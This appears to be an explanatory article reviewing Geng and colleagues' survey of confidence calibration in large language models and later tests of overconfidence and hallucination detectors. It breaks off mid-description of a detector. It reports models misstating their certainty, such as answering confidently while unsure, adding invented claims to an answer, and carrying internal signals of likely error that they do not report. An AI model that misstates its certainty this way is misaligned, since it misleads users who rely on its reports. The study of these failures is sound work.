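# Jiahui Geng's survey on overconfidence and hallucination detection in large language models

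## The survey and what it claims

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Its prose is fluent whether or not it is true, and researchers call fluent output that is false or unsupported a hallucination. Because the style of an answer is little help in spotting hallucinations, some researchers try to give each answer a confidence, which is a number or phrase for how likely the answer is to be correct. Some methods compute the number from the model's probabilities. Others ask the model how sure it is, and the reply is its stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized or linguistic confidence.

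Geng, Cai and colleagues (2024) reviewed this research in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*. They presented it in June 2024 at NAACL, the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Lead author Jiahui Geng was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. The paper also lists Yuxia Wang, Preslav Nakov and Iryna Gurevych at MBZUAI, and Fengyu Cai and Heinz Koeppl at the Technical University of Darmstadt.

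Geng holds a doctorate from the University of Stavanger in Norway and is now an assistant professor at Linköping University in Sweden, working on the safety, trustworthiness and alignment of language models, with the stated aim of building systems that "collaborate safely with humans". Confidence is one of several topics in that work. Geng's Linköping University page also lists AI agents for software engineering and robot learning. The ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers, lists under Geng's name a 2024 study of hallucination detection in models that take images as well as text, a 2025 detector that follows a model's internal activations through a statement, and a 2025 paper on "safety calibration", which uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean refusing dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones.

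### Two things a confidence score can do

Geng and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute confidence. A relative score has to put answers in the right order. Write x for a question, y for its correct answer, ŷ for the model's answer and conf for the confidence attached to it. For any two questions i and j, the requirement is

conf(xᵢ, ŷᵢ) ≤ conf(xⱼ, ŷⱼ) if and only if P(ŷᵢ = yᵢ | xᵢ) ≤ P(ŷⱼ = yⱼ | xⱼ).

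An absolute score has to match accuracy as a number:

P(ŷ = y | conf(x, ŷ) = q) = q.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Overconfidence is a form of miscalibration in which the model's average confidence on a set of answers is higher than its accuracy on that set.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the wrong answers. A model that attaches 95% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, and 85% to answers that are right 40% of the time, is badly overconfident, but anyone who checks the 85% group first will find more of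 the errors. Researchers therefore use a different measure for each property. Expected calibration error measures calibration as the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC measures separation as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Geng and colleagues treat uncertainty as the opposite of confidence. They also use the standard distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data and which more training will not remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more data can reduce.

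Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, assign uncertainty to the question and confidence to one particular answer. Treating the two as opposites is therefore a little too simple for generated text. A model asked for the capital of Australia might put 95% of its probability on Canberra, so uncertainty about the question is low. But models usually pick their words at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so they will occasionally answer Sydney, which has very low confidence. A detector that scored only the question would miss that error. Liu and colleagues note that such cases are more common in text generation than in classification.

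### Why the older methods do not carry over

Research on calibration is older than chatbots, and much of it concerns classifiers, programs that choose a label from a fixed list. A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it chooses. If that confidence is too high, a developer can use temperature scaling, which rescales the model's raw scores by a single constant fitted on held-out data.

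Geng and colleagues give three reasons why this does not transfer directly. First, the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens, so no method can inspect them all. Second, the same meaning can be worded in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" split the probability between them, so a low figure for any one of them may reflect the choice of phrase rather than doubt about the fact. Third, changing the examples in a prompt, or only their order, can change the answer, so a confidence figure measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

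The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The original implementation compares the probabilities of the four option letters, another compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary, and a third uses the probability of the full answer text, adjusted for length.

Geng and colleagues group the newer methods by how much access to the model they need. White-box methods read the model's probabilities or internal activations, and some also compare meanings. Token probabilities are easy to use but reflect many properties of language besides truth. Classifiers trained on activations usually need labelled data and can fail on unfamiliar negated sentences. Black-box methods use only the model's text. They ask the model to state its confidence, sample several answers and check whether they agree, or use the probabilities of a different, open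 model instead. Sampling takes a lot of computation. Using another model's probabilities assumes that the two models are similar, which Geng and colleagues think still needs checking.

### Overconfidence and hallucination in the text

Overconfidence is a secondary topic in the survey, raised through cited results and mostly in passages about something else. In discussing how to improve generated text, Geng and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that machine translation systems had markedly more over-estimated tokens than under-estimated ones. In discussing black-box methods, they mention a mismatch between a model's stated confidence and the probabilities it computes. Their most direct remark is in the future directions, where they report that on question sets built for fact-checking, the stated confidence of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, had much lower calibration error than that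 of open-source models, which tended to be overconfident.

This evidence is weak support for any general claim about language models. The translation result comes from specialised networks far smaller than a modern chatbot. The mismatch between stated and computed confidence does not by itself show overconfidence, since a model could state 60% when its computed confidence is 90%, and neither figure has to match its accuracy. Only the GPT-4V comparison concerns stated confidence in recent general-purpose models, and it covers one kind of task.

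Geng and colleagues write that confidence or uncertainty can serve as a signal for detecting and mitigating hallucinations. They cite methods that look for disagreement among sampled answers, or for low token probabilities, and then check or repair the doubtful passage. The claim is modest. It depends only on relative confidence, so it could hold for a model that is badly overconfident. It also comes with no figure for the share of hallucinations a method catches or the number of true answers it wrongly flags. The sampling methods rely on a model giving varied answers when it lacks confidence, so they would miss a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

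### Applications, and where people come in

The published version has a section on applications with three headings. "Hallucination detection and mitigation" is the use just described. "Ambiguity detection and selective generation" covers systems that hold back an answer when a question is ambiguous or has no answer. Selective generation is the survey's term for selective answering, in which the system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. "Uncertainty-guided data exploitation" covers using confidence to choose data. A developer can select the most informative examples for a prompt, or the items most worth sending to human annotators. A system can also fetch documents when the sentence it is about to write contains low-confidence tokens.

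The survey has no heading for human oversight. People appear in it mainly as annotators, who label the chosen items and disagree with each other about the right label. Geng and colleagues do not describe a person who reviews doubtful answers before anyone acts on them, so anyone who cites the survey in support of human review is adding that step. Such a reviewer could obviously handle the cases where a model abstains.

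Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) came a little closer in the earlier version, *A Survey of Language Model Confidence Estimation and Calibration*, where they wanted models to explain their uncertainty and ask clarifying questions. They also cited work on multi-step planning in which a person is available to help, with statistical guarantees of completing the task "while minimizing human help".

### From the 2023 version to the published one

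Geng and colleagues posted the earlier version in November 2023. UKP (2024), a research group at Darmstadt, still used the old title when it announced the paper's acceptance on 14 March 2024, so the title probably changed during final revision. The published abstract also drops the phrase "the demand for AI safety", against which the 2023 abstract had set the reliability of model output, and refers to factual errors instead.

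Between the 2023 version and the one published in 2024, Geng and colleagues shifted the survey's structure toward large models. They cut the full section on classifiers to a paragraph and a table in the main text, and added separate passages on methods based on internal activations and on stand-in models. They also removed a sentence reporting one study's finding that most modern translation models were "surprisingly miscalibrated", which resulted in severe overconfidence. The published version still cites that study, but for its remedy. The 2023 version also contained an error that could mislead a beginner. In describing a chart with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical, Geng and colleagues misread points above the diagonal as overconfidence, when they show underconfidence. The published description no longer names the axes.

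The largest change concerns hallucination detection, which the 2023 version left to future work. Geng and colleagues saw potential in translation and data-to-text generation, where a checker can compare the output with a source, but wrote that the value of confidence in open-ended generation "remains a point of discussion". They also found existing detectors too coarse, because these judged whole sentences true or false, and asked for finer-grained assessment. Seven months later, the published version listed detection first among the applications and dropped the caveat about open-ended text. New work may explain part of the change. The published version cites a 2024 method that uses token-level uncertainty to find false statements in model-written biographies, which is close to the finer-grained assessment they had asked for. However, a few added citations do not settle the doubt about open-ended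 text in general.

Three open problems remain in the published list:

- **Comprehensive benchmarks.** The authors want common tests across many tasks and domains, with detailed human annotation of long answers. A single confidence score means little for a page of text in which nine statements are true and one is false.
- **Multimodal models.** It was unclear whether methods developed for text work on models that also take images, or whether those models are calibrated.
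- **Human disagreement.** People label the same item differently because the task is vague, the input is ambiguous or their judgements differ. If six annotators in ten call a comment offensive, a model that answers "offensive" with 60% confidence reproduces the split among people. A test that counts the majority label as simply correct will mark the same model as underconfident.

Learning to explain and clarify, a heading of its own in 2023, is no longer on the list.

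### What a review of this kind can establish

A literature review can show which methods exist, what each one assumes and what nobody has studied. It can also supply common terms, which was useful in a field where "calibration" means both correcting a probability and removing a model's preference for option A. Geng and colleagues did not combine the numbers from many studies into one estimate, as some reviews do. Their tables list each study's models, tasks and methods but no scores, so a reader cannot tell from them whether asking a model for its confidence works better than sampling ten answers, or by how much.

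Geng and co-authors write in their limitations section that, without original experiments, they "cannot offer empirical validation" of the ideas they discuss, and that they may have missed important work because the field moves so fast. They also note that there was still no systematic benchmark of calibration methods. When they call a method effective, they are therefore relying on the results reported in the original paper, which used its own models and its own definition of a correct answer.

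### Reception and later reviews

The March 2026 edition of Paper Digest's *Most Influential NAACL 2024 Paper* (2026) ranks the survey 15th among that conference's papers. Paper Digest bases the ranking on citations in research papers and granted patents, according to its *Certificate of Recognition* (2026), which gives the survey's rank but not its citation total. Reviews gather citations more easily than most papers because one reference to a review can replace references to a dozen papers, so the rank is better evidence that researchers use the survey than that they agree with it.

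Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the most pointed response to Geng's survey in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*. They name it as one of three surveys on the subject and object that it covers calibration and applications at the expense of the core techniques. They also criticize Huang and colleagues (2024) for spending too long on older neural networks in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*. Their description of Geng's survey is fair about its emphasis, but calibration was in its title, and they leave calibration out of their own review.

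Xia and colleagues also classify the methods differently. Instead of dividing them by access to the model, they use four classes: stated confidence, information from inside the model, consistency among answers, and semantic clustering. Semantic clustering groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring how widely they spread. Its best-known method is semantic entropy, which Geng and colleagues had grouped with the methods based on token probabilities. The boundaries between the new classes are not sharp either, since work by Lin and colleagues appears under both consistency and clustering. More importantly, Xia and colleagues add experiments that compare representative methods on several datasets.

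Liu and colleagues sort methods by how much computation they need and by the source of the doubt, which may be the question, the reasoning, the model's knowledge or the variation between outputs. A question such as "What is the capital of this country?" calls for clarification, which extra training can't supply, whereas a gap in knowledge calls for a document. They argue that earlier surveys either concentrate on hallucination or force old categories onto new models. They don't single out Geng's survey, and the criticism would only partly apply to it, because it covers methods for detecting ambiguous questions. Geng and colleagues only urge a balance between performance and resources, while Liu and colleagues cite figures of $12,000 per million queries for methods that sample many answers from the largest models, with gains of at most 0.02 in AUROC. The first use Liu and colleagues give for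 uncertainty estimates is picking out low-confidence outputs for human verification, a step that Geng and colleagues leave out.

Some claims to novelty in this literature are overstated. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) presents itself as the first dedicated review of calibration methods and metrics for language models, but a survey with "calibration" in its title had appeared at NAACL ten months earlier. The later review also tests six methods on two datasets, which is a more solid contribution. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2025) offers another taxonomy and adds robotics to the applications covered.

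The call for broader benchmarks has had the most substantial response. *Revisiting uncertainty estimation and calibration of large language models* tests 80 models, from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters, and compares token probabilities with confidence stated in numbers and in words.

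## Tests of whether models are overconfident

To test whether a model is overconfident, a researcher asks it questions with known answers and has it state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. The researcher grades the answers and groups them by stated confidence, often in steps of ten points. The model is overconfident in any group where its average confidence is higher than the percentage of answers it got right.

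### From graded answers to a score

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 48 of them right, and it gives the other 40 with 70% confidence and gets 28 right. Its mean confidence is 85% and its accuracy is 76%, so it is overconfident by nine percentage points. All of the excess comes from the answers given with 95% confidence, only 80% of which are right.

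Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each group's gap by the group's size. If group m holds nₘ of the N answers,

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracy of group m − mean confidence of group m|.

In the example, ECE is 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.70| = 0.09. This matches the overall overconfidence of nine points only because neither group is underconfident. If 36 of the 40 answers at 70% had been right, overall overconfidence would fall to one point, but ECE would rise to 0.17, because it adds the absolute gaps and errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

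ECE also depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries between groups. The Brier score avoids this by scoring every answer separately. With cᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

A right answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The example scores 0.194, and lower is better. A model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. But the score also improves when a model gets more questions right. Correcting the 95% figures to 80% would only lower the example's score to 0.18.

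A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical, with one point for each group. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The overconfident group, with 95% confidence and 80% accuracy, is below it. Geng and colleagues misread this type of chart in the first version of their survey.

### Short questions with known answers

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, trace research on stated confidence back to papers that Geng's survey also drew on. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, and Lin, Hilton and Evans, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, showed that models could express calibrated confidence under suitable conditions. Xiong and colleagues were less encouraging in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023). They found stated confidence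 often too high, though calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test and registered their analysis plan in advance. They gave 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, six sets of questions: true-or-false trivia, science trivia, law-school logic puzzles, reading comprehension, ready-made answers to judge, and a new test called LifeEval. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their favoured answers and were right 79% of the time.

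The nine-point excess varied by task. Models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, and on the ready-made answers, about half of which were false. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

LifeEval isolates the effect of question difficulty on overconfidence. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities come from US life tables. On average, the models stated 34.2% at the one-year margin, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% at the 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%. Average overconfidence on a test therefore depends on how many hard questions it contains as well as on the models.

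Five of the 11 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On LifeEval their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others, and they showed no overconfidence on average. One reservation is that Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 replies such as "maybe", which were few but were the ones that showed uncertainty.

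ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 200 private multiple-choice questions on physical scenes, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that are almost impossible to know, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a given day. The 15 entries include three settings of the same GPT-5 model. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 (best) for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 (worst) for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Opus 4.6, despite its top score, was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

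Blind guessing among four options, with 25% confidence every time, scores 0.1875, and five entries did worse. A calibrated model can also do worse than this baseline, since one that always states 60% confidence would score 0.24. But no calibrated model has an expected score above 0.25, so Flash-Lite's result does show serious miscalibration.

### Longer answers, agents and newer models

Because a multiple-choice question includes the right answer, a model can succeed by ruling out the alternatives. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 matched the 17-year-old's answer correctly in 33 of 36 trials. When it had to estimate the writer's age without options, its accuracy on that answer fell to 26%.

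Confidence in the matching task varied just as widely. Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with 67% confidence, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with 88% confidence. Lee chose three texts whose style misleads readers about the writer's age, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such failures occur.

Multiple-choice tests also miss the confidence a model conveys when nobody asks for a number. Anthropic reports surprisingly many cases in which its model Claude Opus 5 answered confidently although it was unsure. A model could do this in ordinary prose and still give a sensible percentage on request. As ffrench-Constant and co-authors acknowledge, a prompted percentage may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

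*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a long answer that no single score could describe, in which Fable 5 combined accurate tables with three invented claims about a study's design. This is only one case, but the audit also measured models' confidence on 41 questions about a synthetic folder of financial documents. Six models worked as agents that used tools to search the folder, and each attempted every question three times. In one condition the folder held only the documents they needed, and in the other it also held irrelevant ones.

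When given only the documents it needed, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Where Fable 5 reported at least 90% confidence, its confidence averaged 94.5% and 94.8% of its answers were right. When given the full folder, Fable 5 was mildly overconfident in such answers, averaging 93.5% confidence with 88.9% right.

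Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers from the full folder had a confidence of 80% or more. Sánchez later found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their format, and revised grading lowers the share to about 50%. The same grading error probably exaggerates the gaps in the previous paragraph. Both percentages are a warning to users, but they don't measure overconfidence, because even a perfectly calibrated model that states 90% confidence for every answer would make all of its mistakes at 90%.

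Agents may also need to judge their chances before they begin, such as when deciding whether to pass a task to a stronger model. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on command-line tasks from the task description alone. On the easier of two task sets, the amount by which forecasts exceeded actual success ranged from 13 points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, the gaps for these two models were 15 and 41 points.

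In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems from geometric analysis, limited to conjectures where it put its own chance of success at 50% or more. After they removed those that were already solved or had faulty statements, 87 remained. The model's forecasts for these averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine (10.3%), and its expected calibration error was 0.513.

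Part of this gap comes from how the problems were selected. A list of problems that a model rates as solvable will contain many whose difficulty it has underestimated, so a random list might produce a smaller gap. Even so, the forecasts were somewhat useful for choosing problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

Other tests of recent models gave mixed results. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models from June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, but the leading models from July were close to calibrated. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that GPT-6 Luna was overconfident by 18 points and GPT-6 Sol by 16. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable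 5.2 to name the authors of anonymous texts. It was right 87% of the time when it stated at least 25% confidence, which suggests underconfidence unless it stated much higher confidence for most of those answers.

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in four of these studies, and its results depend heavily on the task:

| Task | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI-generated portraits | +0.1 points | *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* |
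| Matching exam answers to writers | +1 point | Lee |
| Answering questions from the needed documents | +15.6 points | Sánchez |
| Forecasting success on open conjectures (Ultra version) | +51.4 points | Khaitan and colleagues |

The tasks differ in more than difficulty, and the last figure comes from forecasts rather than confidence in finished answers. Still, the table is a good reason not to assume that one calibration figure for a model applies to every task.

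### Why confidence and accuracy come apart

Models, like people, tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and co-authors think noise explains much of this pattern. If a model can only roughly tell how hard a question is, its confidence will stay near its usual level while its accuracy rises and falls, even if the model has no general tendency to exaggerate. In LifeEval, accuracy changed by 82 points between the narrowest and widest margins, but confidence changed by only 46.

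Noise probably explains only part of the overconfidence. A model may also lack a relevant fact and have no sign that it is missing, so it cannot lower its confidence to compensate. Training may also raise confidence. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If the people rating the answers prefer an assured tone, the model learns to sound assured. Lee cites a 2026 paper by Xie and colleagues that attributes overconfidence to this kind of training, and reports that training on example answers tends to keep confidence calibrated.

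The effect of reward training on calibration depends on what is rewarded. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for correct answers alone. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly from 0.344 to 0.315 on mathematical tests, but rose from 0.469 to 0.515 on general questions. The reward did not depend on the model's stated confidence, so there was little reason to expect calibration to improve. Since Qwen3-8B was already a finished reasoning model before the experiment, these results do not rule out earlier reward training as a cause of its overconfidence.

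Alternatively, a model may contain useful information about its accuracy but not use it when stating its confidence as a percentage. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested this on three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had the models answer each question 50 times to measure how often they were correct. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict that success rate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

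The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a second probe, which predicted stated confidence, gave another. The cosine similarity between the two directions stayed below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also usually close to a right angle, so the two signals were about as unrelated as if their directions had been chosen at random. Comparing larger sets of directions gave much the same result.

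Miao and Ungar conclude that the models know when they are likely to be wrong and fail to report it, which goes a little beyond the evidence. The researchers fitted the probe using the correct answers, which the model did not have, and the probe may partly detect general signs that a question is hard. But the information was clearly usable, because when they adjusted the activations so that stated confidence followed the probe's estimate, ECE on a mathematics test fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. It is still unknown whether larger models have the same separation.

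Asking for a solution and a confidence figure in the same reply made the relationship between confidence and accuracy worse. The directions for the two then opposed each other, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. This is in some tension with the better calibration of reasoning models in LifeEval, though those models were generally much larger and were trained specifically to reason.

### Training for calibration

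Developers can also put confidence into the reward. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, gave a model a reward of 2p − p² for a correct answer with confidence p, and −p² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²,

which is highest when p = q. The model therefore earns most by stating its actual chance of success. After training, ECE on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model that stated 35.8% for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.23, so the trained model had also learned to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

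The gains shrink on unfamiliar material. Wang's team trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward equivalent to Guo's and got an average ECE of 0.145 on mathematical tests but 0.312 on general questions. They trace part of the problem to the confidence scores that models give before this training. In three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses had confidence below 50%, and reinforcement learning can only reward scores that a model produces.

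Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a training stage before reinforcement learning. This stage trains the model on its own earlier responses, with their confidence figures replaced. Each new figure is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the result of that attempt. If 20 of 50 attempts succeed, a right answer gets 70% and a wrong one 20%. The training data includes equal numbers of responses at each confidence level, so the model also learns to give low figures. The extra stage reduced ECE to 0.086 on mathematics and 0.182 on general questions. Like Guo's method, CalibSFT needs training questions with answers that a program can check, which makes it harder to apply to long reports and open-ended work.

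## Tests of confidence signals as hallucination detectors

A confidence score can detect hallucinations only if it is lower for false answers than for true ones. Training can bring a model's average confidence close to its accuracy, but this does not guarantee that difference.

Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows, for every possible threshold, what share of the correct answers and what share of the wrong ones have confidence above it. If c⁺ is the confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer and c⁻ the confidence in a randomly chosen wrong one, the area under the curve is

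AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻).

A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A model that states the same confidence for every answer also scores 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

The model in the earlier example gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, 48 of them right, and 40 answers with 70% confidence, 28 of them right. Its 76 right and 24 wrong answers form 1,824 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 576 pairs and the same confidence in 912. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (576 + 456) / 1,824, or 0.57. Lowering the 95% confidence to 80% would make the model perfectly calibrated, but AUROC would stay at 0.57 because the answers would still be ranked in the same order.

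AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so a user can't work out from AUROC alone how many of a detector's flags will be wrong. Suppose a detector flags 80% of false answers and 10% of true ones. If 24 of 100 answers are false, it will flag about 27 answers, and about 19 of those flags will be correct. If only 2 of 100 are false, it will flag about 11, and fewer than 2 of those flags will be correct.

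### How the signals work

The survey by Geng and colleagues already describes most of the signals used in later tests. The simplest is token probability. A program multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens, or averages their logarithms so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. Some versions use the lowest token probability instead, since an average can hide one improbable token.

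Kadavath and colleagues proposed P(True) in 2022. After the model answers, the developer shows it the answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True". Because the judgement is a single token, the many possible wordings of the answer matter less.

Probes trained on answers labelled true or false can also detect hallucinations. One well-known probe, SAPLMA, uses the activations at the last token of a statement.

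Other methods check whether several sampled answers agree. SelfCheckGPT samples more answers to the same question and checks whether they support the first one. Its five variants judge support by short word sequences, overall similarity, answers to questions about the text, logical entailment, or the verdict of a prompted language model. Semantic entropy also uses several samples, but groups them by meaning.

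When a provider hides a model's token probabilities, an open model's probabilities can be used instead. Geng's survey cites work in which combining those probabilities with the closed model's stated confidence gave better confidence estimates.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short pass through the model |
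| Probe | Internal activations, plus labelled answers for training | Almost none after training |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text only | Several more answers, plus comparisons |
| Semantic entropy | Text; the original version also uses token probabilities | Several more answers, plus comparisons |
| Surrogate model | Probabilities of a second, open model | One pass through the second model |

### Semantic entropy and errors that a model repeats

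Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues added a version that needs no token probabilities, as Xia and colleagues recount. In that version, a developer samples perhaps ten answers, and a second program checks whether each answer entails the others. Two answers that entail each other, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", go into the same group. If pₖ is the share of samples in group k,

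H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ.

If the ten samples split 7, 2 and 1 over three meanings, the terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten different meanings would give the maximum of 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0 whether they are true or false, so a falsehood that the model repeats every time gets the same score as a well-known fact.

*Position*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this weakness affects the whole field. It describes most current methods as a form of clustering, which measures how consistent a model is with itself without checking its output against facts.

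In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. They built two test sets with equal numbers of errors, one containing only self-consistent errors and the other only errors that varied between samples. On science questions with Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for the varying errors and 0.46 for the self-consistent ones.

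The second figure was almost inevitable, since Tan and colleagues had selected those errors for their lack of variation. Signals that don't compare samples give more informative results. On the same questions, P(True) fell from 0.76 to 0.63 and a trained probe from 0.92 to 0.79. Repeated errors are therefore harder to detect even for these methods, though the probe still did much better than guessing.

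Sampling may miss a larger share of errors as models grow. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between runs became much rarer with size, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) also found repeated errors harder to detect than varying ones, in four models and on three sets of factual questions. Two of its signals showed this difference, agreement between runs and the course of a single run.

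A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's repeated errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. The method will not catch misconceptions that both models learned from the same sources. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) concludes that outside evidence is the most direct check on confident false knowledge.

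### Comparisons on the same questions

The survey calls for common benchmarks, which matter here because a method's score depends on the questions used to test it. Xia and colleagues tested 12 methods on five question sets, all with Llama-3.1-8B. For each question, they sampled one answer at a low temperature, which makes output less random, and 20 more at a high temperature.

No method was best on every test. Asking the model for its confidence in a second turn worked best on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, but was among the weakest methods on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers to trivia questions. Methods that compared the meanings of sampled answers did best on TriviaQA and on school mathematics problems. On the mathematics problems, the 20% of answers rated most confident by semantic entropy were all correct, as were the top 20% under a simpler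 entailment check.

The ranking reversed on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, where P(True) and stated confidence did best and the methods that compared meanings did poorly. Xia and colleagues suggest that agreement stops being useful when the model's knowledge gaps are too large. That is plausible but untested. The comparison also used only one small model, so it can't show whether a larger one would have the same problem.

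*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared signals that require less computation, using 1,000 TriviaQA questions and an even smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. The AUROC was 0.554 for stated confidence, 0.701 for the entropy of the first token's probabilities, and 0.805 for a probe on the last layer. The model put nearly 98% of its answers at the top of the confidence scale, so stated confidence could do little to rank them.

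Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten-sample self-consistency. The self-consistency score counts how many of the ten samples are correct, so it can't be used as a detector without the answer key.

However, the count of correct samples was useful for training. Cacioli taught the model to state low confidence on questions where few samples were correct and high confidence where most were. In this exploratory version, AUROC for stated confidence on new questions rose to 0.774 without extra sampling, but accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. The preregistered version left out questions the model usually got wrong, so the training data contained almost no examples of low confidence, and AUROC fell to 0.509.

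### A detector that follows the whole sentence

Geng was the corresponding author of *HD-NDEs* (2025), which addresses a weakness of probes that use only the last token. "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" end in the same words, and their last-token activations can be nearly identical even though one statement is false.

HD-NDEs instead treats the activations at successive tokens as points on a path. It first compresses each token's activations to 1,024 numbers. A neural network, f, then describes how a hidden state z changes along the path. In the simplest variant,

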